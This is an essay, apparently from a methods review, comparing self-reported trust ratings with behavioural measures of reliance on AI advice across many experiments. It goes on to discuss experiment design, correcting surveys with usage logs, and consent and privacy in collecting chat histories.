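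Most experiments that allow this comparison used questions about trust or preference. Only one experiment discussed here included a question about how much the advice had changed people's minds.

### Deciding once or twice

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read the grades and backgrounds of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. About half of the participants worked in a two-stage design, and the rest worked in a one-stage design, where they saw the AI's prediction from the start. Within each design, about half also saw an explanation listing three facts about the student that supported the prediction.

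Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire with 5-point answers. These were the average scores:

| | One-stage design | Two-stage design |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 |

The two-stage design had no significant overall effect on trust ratings, but its effect depended on whether people saw explanations. With or without explanations, people in the two-stage design followed wrong predictions more often, and the published coefficient implies that their odds of doing so were about 1.6 times as high. A researcher who had only the ratings might therefore recommend having people decide first when the AI gives explanations, while one who had only the decisions would warn against it.

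The two measures may disagree less than this suggests. Averaged over the groups with and without explanations, trust was 3.27 in the two-stage design and 3.17 in the one-stage design, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.23 either way. By a standard conversion, the effect on over-reliance was about 0.25 standard deviations, so the true effects could easily be the same size. The fact that only one result was significant is, by itself, weak evidence that they differ.

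The questionnaire asked how dependable and technically competent the AI seemed, not how much participants relied on it. The AI was equally competent in both designs, so accurate answers would probably have differed little between them. The over-reliance result is also limited because it is based on the same four students for every participant. Deciding first might have had a different effect with four other students.

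The increase in over-reliance was surprising because researchers have proposed the two-stage design as a way to reduce it. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced over-reliance, compared with a one-stage design with explanations, and also lowered rated trust. In another experiment they cite, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they decided first. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of giving a first answer made their own participants more open to the AI's suggestion. That is possible, but they didn't test this. It remains unclear whether a two-stage design generally raises or lowers reliance. Two studies may therefore report different rates of over-reliance simply because participants saw the advice at different points.

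### An AI that becomes more or less accurate

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, varied the accuracy of an automated aid. They analysed data from 80 online participants, who judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. Each participant completed six blocks of 50 pictures, answering before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. For half the participants, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%. After every tenth picture, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with "I can trust the automated detection system".

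Switching followed accuracy. According to the fitted trends, the switch fraction rose by about 10 percentage points over the six blocks in the first group and fell by about 15 in the second. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the groups' patterns differed significantly. Trust ratings showed no sign of such a difference.

The lack of a detected effect on trust is more likely due to missing feedback than to low statistical power (too small a chance of detecting a real effect). The sample was small, but an effect on trust as large as the one on switching would probably have shown up. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct, so their main clue to the aid's accuracy was how often it agreed with them. For someone who is right 70% of the time, agreement would rise from 50% to 70% as the aid improved, which would be easy to miss over 300 pictures. Participants also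 rated the same statement 30 times during the task, so some may have stopped reconsidering their answer.

If participants didn't notice the aid's accuracy changing, their switching may have changed because their disagreements with the aid did. Someone who is right 70% of the time will be wrong in 30% of their disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, and in all of their disagreements with an aid that is always right. People probably feel less sure of their wrong answers, which would make them more willing to switch. If they switch in 50% of disagreements when they are wrong and 35% when they are right, the switch fraction will rise from about 40% to 50% as the aid improves, even if their trust stays the same. The increase in the first group was about that size.

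Holland and colleagues believe that participants couldn't tell when their first answers were wrong. If so, this explanation fails. Reporting how often participants switched from correct first answers, and separately how often they switched from wrong ones, would settle the question.

Their experiment followed one by Rittenberg and colleagues, in which rated trust fell in both groups, even though the aid was improving in one of them. Participants' answers in that group became more accurate, which suggested that they relied on the aid more even as they trusted it less. However, the gain in accuracy doesn't show that they followed the aid more often, because people who follow an aid at a constant rate also do better as it improves.

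### Better ratings, same decisions

In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, people who had talked to a chatbot rated it far more trustworthy than others rated a human advisor (5.64 against 4.35 out of 7) and found its advice more convincing. Yet donations from the £97 prize hardly differed, averaging £25.80 after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person, and £30.40 with no advice. The paper's title says that people prefer AI advice, but each participant rated only one advisor and nobody chose between them.

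The experiment had about 420 people making decisions, too few to rule out a modest effect on donations. By a rough calculation, the chatbot may have lowered donations by up to £10 or raised them by up to £1, compared with no advice. Maier and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about five times as likely if the chatbot and the human advisors had the same effect as if their effects differed. When the chatbot was compared with no advice, the ratio was only 2.4, which is weak evidence that it had no effect.

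A better explanation for the mismatch is that donation size doesn't measure reliance. When advisors named an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and human advisors suggested £35.90. The chatbot also supported people's existing plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Someone who trusts an advisor completely has no reason to change a plan the advisor supports.

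Participants who talked to the chatbot reported that the advice had changed their minds slightly more, but this does not necessarily conflict with the donation results. If one person raises a donation by £20 and another cuts theirs by £20, both can truthfully report a change of mind, even though the average donation stays the same. Also, only 64% of people with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human, and among those who did, the chatbot's advantage in reported change of mind was no longer significant.

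Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, had people forecast geopolitical events in two studies and asked them directly which kind of advice they preferred. Participants preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, they preferred a combination of human and algorithmic advice to either alone. None of these preferences affected how persuasive they found the advice. Persuasiveness depended more on how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the advisor was relative to them.

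Both results could be accurate. Someone who would choose a political analyst over an algorithm may still find a particular forecast from the algorithm worth considering when they revise their own, because revising doesn't require them to compare the two sources. Asking people which source they prefer is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do with the advice they get.

This difference may also explain a contradiction in earlier research on feedback. People who forecast from facts about each case preferred algorithms until they received feedback on the results, and then preferred human judgement. Studies of forecasting from a series of past values found the reverse. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point out that the first set of studies measured preferences and the second measured how people used advice. The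 tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

### Raising the stakes

*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) compared "perceived trust", a rating, with "demonstrated trust", the share of decisions that people handed over to an AI. The 360 participants first practised on five mushrooms, with explanations of the AI's predictions. For each of the next 20, they either classified the mushroom as edible or poisonous themselves or let the AI decide without seeing its prediction. A correct answer earned 15 points. For a wrong one, about half of the participants lost 10 points and the rest lost 25.

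People let the AI decide 35% of the time, and the size of the penalty made no significant difference. They also rated their trust before and after the 20 mushrooms by choosing one of five statements, from "I distrust the model" to "I trust the model". The size of the penalty had no significant overall effect on these ratings either. It seemed to have a different effect on people who had practised with interactive explanations, but this result was barely significant, and follow-up tests found no differences between the groups they compared.

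So a researcher would probably have drawn the same conclusion about penalties from either measure, but that conclusion is uncertain. The published test statistics imply that the two penalty groups differed by about five percentage points in how often they let the AI decide, and I roughly calculate that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

The larger penalty may also have affected people in opposite ways. Participants misclassified 45% of the mushrooms they judged themselves, while the AI misclassified about 20% of those it received. With the smaller penalty, letting the AI decide therefore earned about 10 points per mushroom, and deciding alone earned about 4. With the larger penalty, letting the AI decide earned about 7 and deciding alone lost about 3. The larger penalty gave people more reason to let the AI decide, but it may also have made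 some more reluctant to give up control. If some handed over more decisions and others fewer, the average would hardly have changed.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues emphasise a different mismatch. Trust ratings were higher after the 20 mushrooms than before, even though participants had made 65% of the decisions themselves. This compares a change in ratings with a single average for behaviour. Participants saw straight away whether each decision was correct, so they could learn during the task that the AI did better than they did. They may have been handing more decisions to the AI by the end, which the average would not show.

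Both measures clearly changed in a driving simulator. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people use an automated car that let them watch YouTube videos but left them responsible for taking over if something went wrong. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. On the second there was heavy rain, visibility was poor, and the car occasionally swerved towards the lane marking. Participants also believed that half of their pay depended on how well that drive went. These were the averages:

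| | First drive | Second drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

Ebinger and colleagues asked about trust "at the moment" eight times during each drive, so the ratings covered the same minutes as the behaviour. The swerves were also much easier to notice than the slow change in accuracy in Holland and colleagues' experiment. Both features probably helped the ratings and behaviour to agree.

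The riskier drive always came second, but Ebinger and colleagues argue reasonably that this order would have worked against their result, because people tend to trust and use automation more with experience. A more serious problem is that the drives differed in several ways at once. Swerving adds risk but is also a sign that the automation is performing badly, so the experiment can't show whether higher stakes alone would have changed either measure. Asking drivers about their trust shortly after each swerve might also have made them more watchful.

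For 20 of the participants, the car swerved into the next lane early in a third drive. Their trust ratings fell and then recovered gradually. They also watched the road more, but their return to the video was not as gradual. Ratings and behaviour may therefore change at different speeds even when they change in the same direction, though 20 people are too few to establish that.

### How the advice is presented

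Explanations and a chatbot's manner usually have subtler effects than a swerving car, so their effects are harder to detect in experiments. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), 380 people estimated rents for subletting six flats, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and revised their estimates. The recommendation was always 10% to 20% above or below the first estimate. One group saw no explanation, a second saw which features of the flat had affected the recommendation, and a third saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the recommendation to change.

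Afterwards, participants completed the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. Average trust was about 5 out of 7 in all three groups. When the AI recommended a lower rent, weight of advice was significantly higher with counterfactual explanations (0.78) than without any explanation (0.69). When it recommended a higher rent, weight of advice was 0.67 with counterfactual explanations and 0.69 without any explanation.

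Only behaviour seems to have changed here, but the evidence is weak. Counterfactual explanations had no significant effect across all six flats, and the researchers analysed higher and lower recommendations separately only after noticing a pattern in the results. With several kinds of explanation and two kinds of recommendation to compare, one significant difference could easily be due to chance. The paper also cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

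Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, varied a chatbot's tone and whether it tailored its explanations to the user. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve it. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again. The chatbot was warm with some participants, using praise and emojis, and neutral with others. It also related its arguments to some participants' work, studies or hobbies.

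Neither warmth nor tailoring had a significant effect on 7-point trust ratings or on decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot. But warmth and tailoring did affect how much people's confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell about seven points less when the chatbot had only one of these features than when it had neither, and about as much when it had both as when it had neither.

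Confidence in the experts is also self-reported, so the clearest mismatch in this experiment is between two kinds of rating. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a shift of a few points may have been too small to change a yes-or-no decision. A rough calculation supports this. About 290 people initially approved the budget, so a comparison between the warm and neutral chatbots would have reliably detected only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more in how many switched.

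Yes-or-no decisions can still be sensitive enough to detect small differences. Mishra and colleagues calculated that their used-car experiment, with 16 decisions per person, would reliably detect a difference of 3.7 percentage points in correct answers. They treat smaller differences as limits on how large an effect could be and don't conclude that there was no effect. An AI system's wording can also change both ratings and behaviour. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty made people less inclined to trust the system and less likely to agree with it.

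In one result from the flood-barrier experiment, ratings and behaviour did go in opposite directions. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly thought the chatbot less competent, yet were more likely to end up agreeing with it. They may have found its arguments useful without thinking highly of it. However, the researchers didn't assign people different levels of AI knowledge, so something else about these people could explain both findings.

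### Sorting the results

The table groups the main results by which measure changed. Two experiments found no clear change in either trust ratings or decisions, so they have their own category.

| What changed | Comparison | Ratings | Behaviour | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Riskier drive (Ebinger and colleagues) | Trust fell | Drivers took over more and watched the road more | The car also swerved, and the riskier drive came second |
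| Only ratings | Chatbot or human advisor (Maier and colleagues) | Chatbot rated far higher | Donations similar | Advisors suggested similar amounts |
| Only ratings | Human or algorithmic advice (Himmelstein and Budescu) | Preference depended on the subject | Preference didn't affect persuasion | Preferring a source differs from judging one forecast |
| Only behaviour | Changing accuracy (Holland and colleagues) | No detectable change | Switching followed accuracy | Disagreements may have changed, not willingness to switch |
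| Only behaviour | Two-stage design (Spillner and colleagues) | No significant overall change | More over-reliance | The two effects may be the same size |
| Only behaviour | Counterfactual explanations (*Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance*) | No significant change | Greater weight on advice to lower the rent | One significant result among several tests |
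| Opposite directions | Greater self-rated knowledge of AI (Yazan and colleagues) | Lower trust in the chatbot's competence | More people sided with the chatbot | Compares people who already differed |
| Opposite directions | Improving aid (Rittenberg and colleagues) | Trust fell | Answers became more accurate | A better aid improves answers even if reliance is constant |
| Neither | Larger penalty (Abbaspour Onari and colleagues) | No significant overall change | No significant change | Could have missed a difference of several percentage points |
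| Neither | Warm or tailored chatbot (Yazan and colleagues) | No significant change in trust | No significant change | Could have missed a fairly large difference in switching |

Ratings and behaviour went in opposite directions in two cases, but neither is strong evidence, because one compares people who already differed and the other doesn't measure reliance directly. The cases in which only ratings changed are more convincing, but they mostly show that people can think well of an advisor, or prefer one source to another, without changing what they do. A designer who used those ratings to predict reliance would have expected a change in behaviour that the experiments didn't find.

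The table also can't show how often each pattern occurs. Researchers have more reason to write about a surprising mismatch than about two measures that agree, so mismatches may be less common than the published examples suggest.

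## How to choose and combine the two kinds of measure

Many of these mismatches cause trouble only when a researcher uses one measure to support a claim about what the other measures. For example, nurses' ratings are the best evidence that they feel pressured by the AI, and a record of their decisions couldn't refute that claim because it is about their experience. But ratings can't establish that nurses follow the AI when it is wrong, however well the questions are worded, because that claim is about their decisions.

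| Claim | Best evidence | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| People trusted the AI or felt influenced by it | Ratings | Separate questions about trust and influence |
| People intend to use the AI again | Ratings, checked against a later choice | A real opportunity to use it or not |
| The AI changed people's decisions | Decisions | A comparison with people who got no advice |
| People over-relied on the AI | Decisions where the AI was wrong | Known correct answers |
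| People use AI a lot, or mainly for certain tasks | Usage logs | Coverage of every tool they use |

Stated intentions may not predict behaviour. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group of people whether they would prefer to do simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, alone or with an AI. This group chose the AI for 33% of tasks. A second group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. The researchers used separate groups because stating a preference might have changed what people then did, so they can't tell which individuals misjudged themselves. The first group also gave preferences rather than predictions, and someone may prefer to work alone but still use a chatbot that is already open.

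People's ratings of their own skill also can't replace measures of their decisions. When Verí combined three studies, people's ratings of their own AI literacy correlated at only about .06 with their test scores.

### One experiment with both measures

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an AI influences people who judge whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake, and how accurately those people can report that influence. The researcher recruits 300 people and randomly assigns 200 to get advice from the AI and 100 to get none. Everyone judges 50 reviews in five blocks of ten, judging each review twice. Between the two judgments, the advice group sees the AI's verdict and the other group sees the review again.

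A computer picks three reviews in every block to receive wrong advice, separately for each person. This keeps the results from depending on a few particular reviews, as Spillner and colleagues' results may have depended on four particular students. The advice is simulated, so the researcher should tell participants this afterwards. Before the task, a short quiz can check that people know they may change their answers, as in *More Isn't Always Better*. A bonus for both first and final answers gives them a reason to try each time.

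The no-advice group shows how often people change their minds anyway. The software assigns a verdict to each of this group's reviews but never displays it. Suppose that in the last block, people in the advice group switch to the AI's answer on an average of 1.8 reviews, while people in the no-advice group switch to the hidden verdict on 0.3. The advice then caused about 1.5 switches per person.

A no-advice group can also reveal effects that measures of switching miss. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice declined to answer less often than people without it, by about 16 percentage points.

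If people must see the advice from the start, the researcher can still estimate its influence by comparing them with a group that gets no advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for each case. Suppose 40% of the no-advice group disagree with the AI about a review, but only 25% of the advice group do. The advice has removed 15 of a possible 40 percentage points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of 37.5%. This rate describes the group, so it can't show which individuals the AI influenced. The paper also sets the rate to zero for cases where people moved away from the advice, which can inflate the average when samples are small.

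After the last block, the advice group answers one question: "On how many of the last 10 reviews did you change your answer because of the AI?" Comparing the groups shows that the average answer should be about 1.5. If the average report is 0.9, people underreport the AI's influence by 0.6 switches, or 40%. To check individuals, the researcher has to compare each report with that person's logged switches, a few of which would have happened anyway.

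Ten reviews are enough to check the self-reports because the question is about those same ten. The other 40 give a steadier measure of how much each person tends to rely on the AI, and the question can't have affected those reviews because it is asked after them. The researcher shouldn't announce the question in advance, or people may keep count.

Asking during the task would rely less on memory, but Kohn and colleagues warn that interrupting people with a questionnaire can change the task and worsen their performance. Asking straight after the task is a reasonable compromise. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an app on 495 adolescents' phones recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents reported an average of 1.63 hours when asked just after the recording period, and 1.44 when asked about the past year. This supports asking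 soon about a definite period, although matching averages don't prove that individuals were accurate.

Everyone in the advice group also completes a trust questionnaire after the last block. Half complete it before the count question and half after, so the researcher can see whether answering one affects answers to the other. The researcher scores trust separately and should never average it with the count. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing behavioural measures with ratings of this kind to help separate trust from other causes of reliance.

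Balancing the order of the measures stops order from favouring one of them, but a small study may not detect whether order affects the answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, ran a list experiment with almost 2,000 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies. Their estimate of the share who had used AI to help complete a study differed by 6.7 percentage points depending on which list came first. The confidence interval for that difference ran from −3.6 to 17.2 points, so even with a sample that large, they couldn't tell whether order mattered.

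The researcher should report the correlation between people's own counts of their switches and the logged counts, the average error with its sign, and the average size of the errors ignoring sign, each with a confidence interval. When He and colleagues asked people how many answers they had got right, they calculated both kinds of error.

If the experiment also tests a safeguard, the researcher should report the errors separately for people with and without it. Bursztyn and colleagues note that social desirability bias can distort the measured effects of treatments. For example, a warning against over-reliance might make people less willing to admit that they followed the AI, even if they followed it just as often. Reported switches would then fall, and the warning would seem to have worked.

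### Correcting a survey with a smaller set of logs

Outside the laboratory, a researcher can often survey thousands of people but get logs from only a few. Surveys alone can be badly wrong. *Underreporting of AI use* reports that survey estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting.

One remedy is to find out how reported use relates to logged use among the people who supply both, then apply that relationship to everyone else. The simplest version is a straight line:

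$$\text{estimated logged use} = a + b \times \text{reported use}$$

Statisticians call this regression calibration. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a health study of 16,415 people who reported what they ate. A smaller group also gave urine samples, which show how much potassium a person has consumed. The researchers used that group's results to estimate everyone else's intake.

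Suppose 1,000 employees report how many times they used the company's chatbot last week, and 100 of them also share their logs:

| Reported uses | Average logged uses | Employees who shared logs | Other employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 450 |
| 10 | 16 | 30 | 270 |
| 20 | 28 | 50 | 180 |

The line through these averages is 4 + 1.2 × reported use. The other 900 employees reported an average of 7 uses, so their estimated average is 4 + (1.2 × 7), or 12.4. This estimate is correct if they misreport in the same way as the 100 who shared their logs. Their reported average of 7 is too low, and the logged average of 19.6 is too high because heavy users were more willing to share their logs.

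The estimate is for the group, and individuals may be far from it. In *Wired to be connected*, a study that logged 38 people's phones, the 16 who said they used Facebook for 10 to 20 minutes a day averaged 24 minutes, but individuals ranged from 5 to 66 minutes.

If the 100 employees were instead a random sample, their logged average would already be a fair estimate for the company, and the survey would mainly make that estimate more precise. The improvement may be small. Parry and colleagues found an average correlation of .38 between self-reports and logs for digital media. At that correlation, the other 900 survey answers would add about as much precision as 15 more logs.

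Now suppose the company employs engineers and lawyers, and both groups use the chatbot 20 times a week on average. Engineers report 80% of their use, an average of 16. Lawyers worry about what clients would think and report only 40%, an average of 8. If only engineers share their logs, the equation is estimated use = 1.25 × reported use. This correctly gives 20 for the engineers but only 10 for the lawyers. The corrected survey would show lawyers using the chatbot half as much as engineers, when the two groups use it equally.

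Logs from both departments would help only if the researcher also allowed for the difference between them. A single line fitted to equal numbers of engineers and lawyers would give the correct average for the company but would still show engineers using the chatbot more. A separate equation for lawyers, 2.5 × reported use, would give the correct figure of 20. But enough lawyers would have to share their logs, and those who did would have to be no more candid in the survey than those who refused.

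Groups misreport by different amounts. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* compared self-reports with logs for 319 students. Men averaged 88 minutes a day in the logs and reported 110, while women averaged 111 and reported 169. The gap between men and women was 23 minutes in the logs and 59 in the self-reports.

The correction depends on several assumptions. The logs must measure the right thing, with no consistent error. The relationship between reports and logs must be the same for people who didn't share their logs, which is more likely if the researcher chooses the logged sample at random from the survey. If the researcher uses the corrected figures to study something else, such as stress, people under more stress must misreport in the same way as people under less. The adolescent phone study gives some reason to doubt this last assumption, because reported social media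 use over the past year was related to symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, but logged use was not.

Boe and colleagues add two rules. The equation that corrects the reports should include the same background variables as the later analysis. When they left one of these variables, dietary supplement use, out of the later analysis of potassium and high blood pressure, a clear association shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error should also reflect the uncertainty in the correction. Ignoring that uncertainty made their standard error 11% too small. *mecor* (2021) describes free software for corrections of this general kind.

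Logs from one set of people and survey answers from another can't be combined in this way. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. They also examined the ChatGPT histories of a separate group of 408 workers who used it at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it to help complete a study. About 63% of the surveyed workers were also weekly users. If they behaved like the workers who donated their histories, about 43% of everyone surveyed should have said yes.

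That gap suggests a lot of underreporting, but the donors may have been unusual. They had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, so if the software that classified their chats made a single mistake, it could count a worker who had never used AI on a study as one who had. Concealment probably explains little of the gap, because the list experiment, which hid individual answers, produced an estimate of only 14%. Since AI helped with only 1% of the donors' submissions, many workers may have forgotten using it.

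### Consent, privacy and who shares their logs

Under the European Union's data protection law, people can ask a company for the data it holds about them and then donate it to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 300 people's ChatGPT histories this way. Donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. This requirement makes sense for studying how use changes over time, but it excludes light users, so the sample's average wouldn't apply to the public.

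People also drop out at each step. Of the 2,884 people eligible for the study that first collected the chat histories Sehgal and colleagues used, 767 donated theirs, and 408 ended up in the final analysis. Among the 767, those who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. That is reassuring about the last step, but the people who refused at the start can't be compared in this way because nobody has their logs.

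People who donate their chats aren't always the heaviest users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who had used companion chatbots for longer were more likely to donate, but people who used them more intensively were less likely to. The paper adjusted for this with a statistical model of who donates. The adjusted results can still be wrong if donors and refusers differ in unmeasured ways.

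Even a complete history from one tool may miss much of a person's AI use. Over three-quarters of the donors in Sehgal and colleagues' study used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers had no logs from those services.

Chat histories can include medical worries and other people's secrets, so researchers should collect as little as they can. Times and counts are enough to measure how often someone uses a chatbot. When researchers need the text, donors can remove sensitive parts on their own computers before sending it, as they could in the companion study. Donors may remove the same conversations they would hide in a survey, so researchers should at least ask to keep a count of what was removed.

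A consent form should also explain who else will handle the data. The form in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) stated that OpenAI would process participants' messages and that participants could withdraw and have their data deleted. But anyone who withdrew early lost the whole $75 payment, which could have pressured people to stay. Paying for each completed stage would reduce that pressure.

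Sehgal and colleagues wrote in their follow-up form that they might connect participants' answers to "prior research records", but they didn't name the ChatGPT histories that participants had donated months earlier. A university ethics board approved the study, but naming the histories would have been clearer. Researchers who fear that naming them would change people's answers can run the survey first and then ask for explicit permission to link the answers to the histories.

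If donors will see an analysis of their own data, they should take the survey first, because a survey taken afterwards would no longer measure what they had believed about their use. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave 52 donors a report on how often they had asked chatbots to make personal judgements and decisions for them. Donors had underestimated how often they did this, and many were surprised and planned to do it less.

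Sharing rates can be high when the data are less personal. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), 91.7% of 205 Swiss residents agreed to donate data from a chatbot they had used during the experiment. Those given detailed controls used them to limit what the data could be used for and how long researchers could keep them. A researcher asking for a year of private chats should expect more refusals. Employees may find it hard to refuse an employer, so it would be better for an outside team to collect the data and give the company only group totals.

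### When self-reports are all there is

Logs are sometimes impossible to get, for example when staff use personal accounts on their own phones or a researcher has to ask about last year. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) analysed 98 reports of how often people in a software organisation used AI, with no logs to check them. The organisation commissioned the research and one of its staff did the interviews, which may have affected the answers. The paper therefore presents its figures as self-reports and doesn't count people who reported infrequent use as non-users. These figures are still enough to show a manager which teams to ask about training.

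Cheap surveys can also gain some of the accuracy of logs. *Safety Nudges* (2026) asks people to look over their chat history from the past month and estimate how many messages they sent per day. Participants don't have to share their conversations, but some will probably answer without checking their history.

Self-reports are weaker for tracking change over time. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) argues that students' reports reflect the social conditions in which they feel able to disclose their AI use. If a university relaxes its rules and reported use rises from 40% to 60%, more students may be using AI, or users may just be more willing to admit it. Repeating the survey would not distinguish between these explanations, but even a small set of usage logs from before and after the rule change might.

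Without logs, a researcher can still publish a range for the share of staff who use AI. If 30% of staff report using it, no non-users claim to use it, and between half and all of the users report their use, the true figure is between 30% and 60%. A range that wide may be enough to decide whether to offer a training course, but not to judge whether last year's course changed anything.
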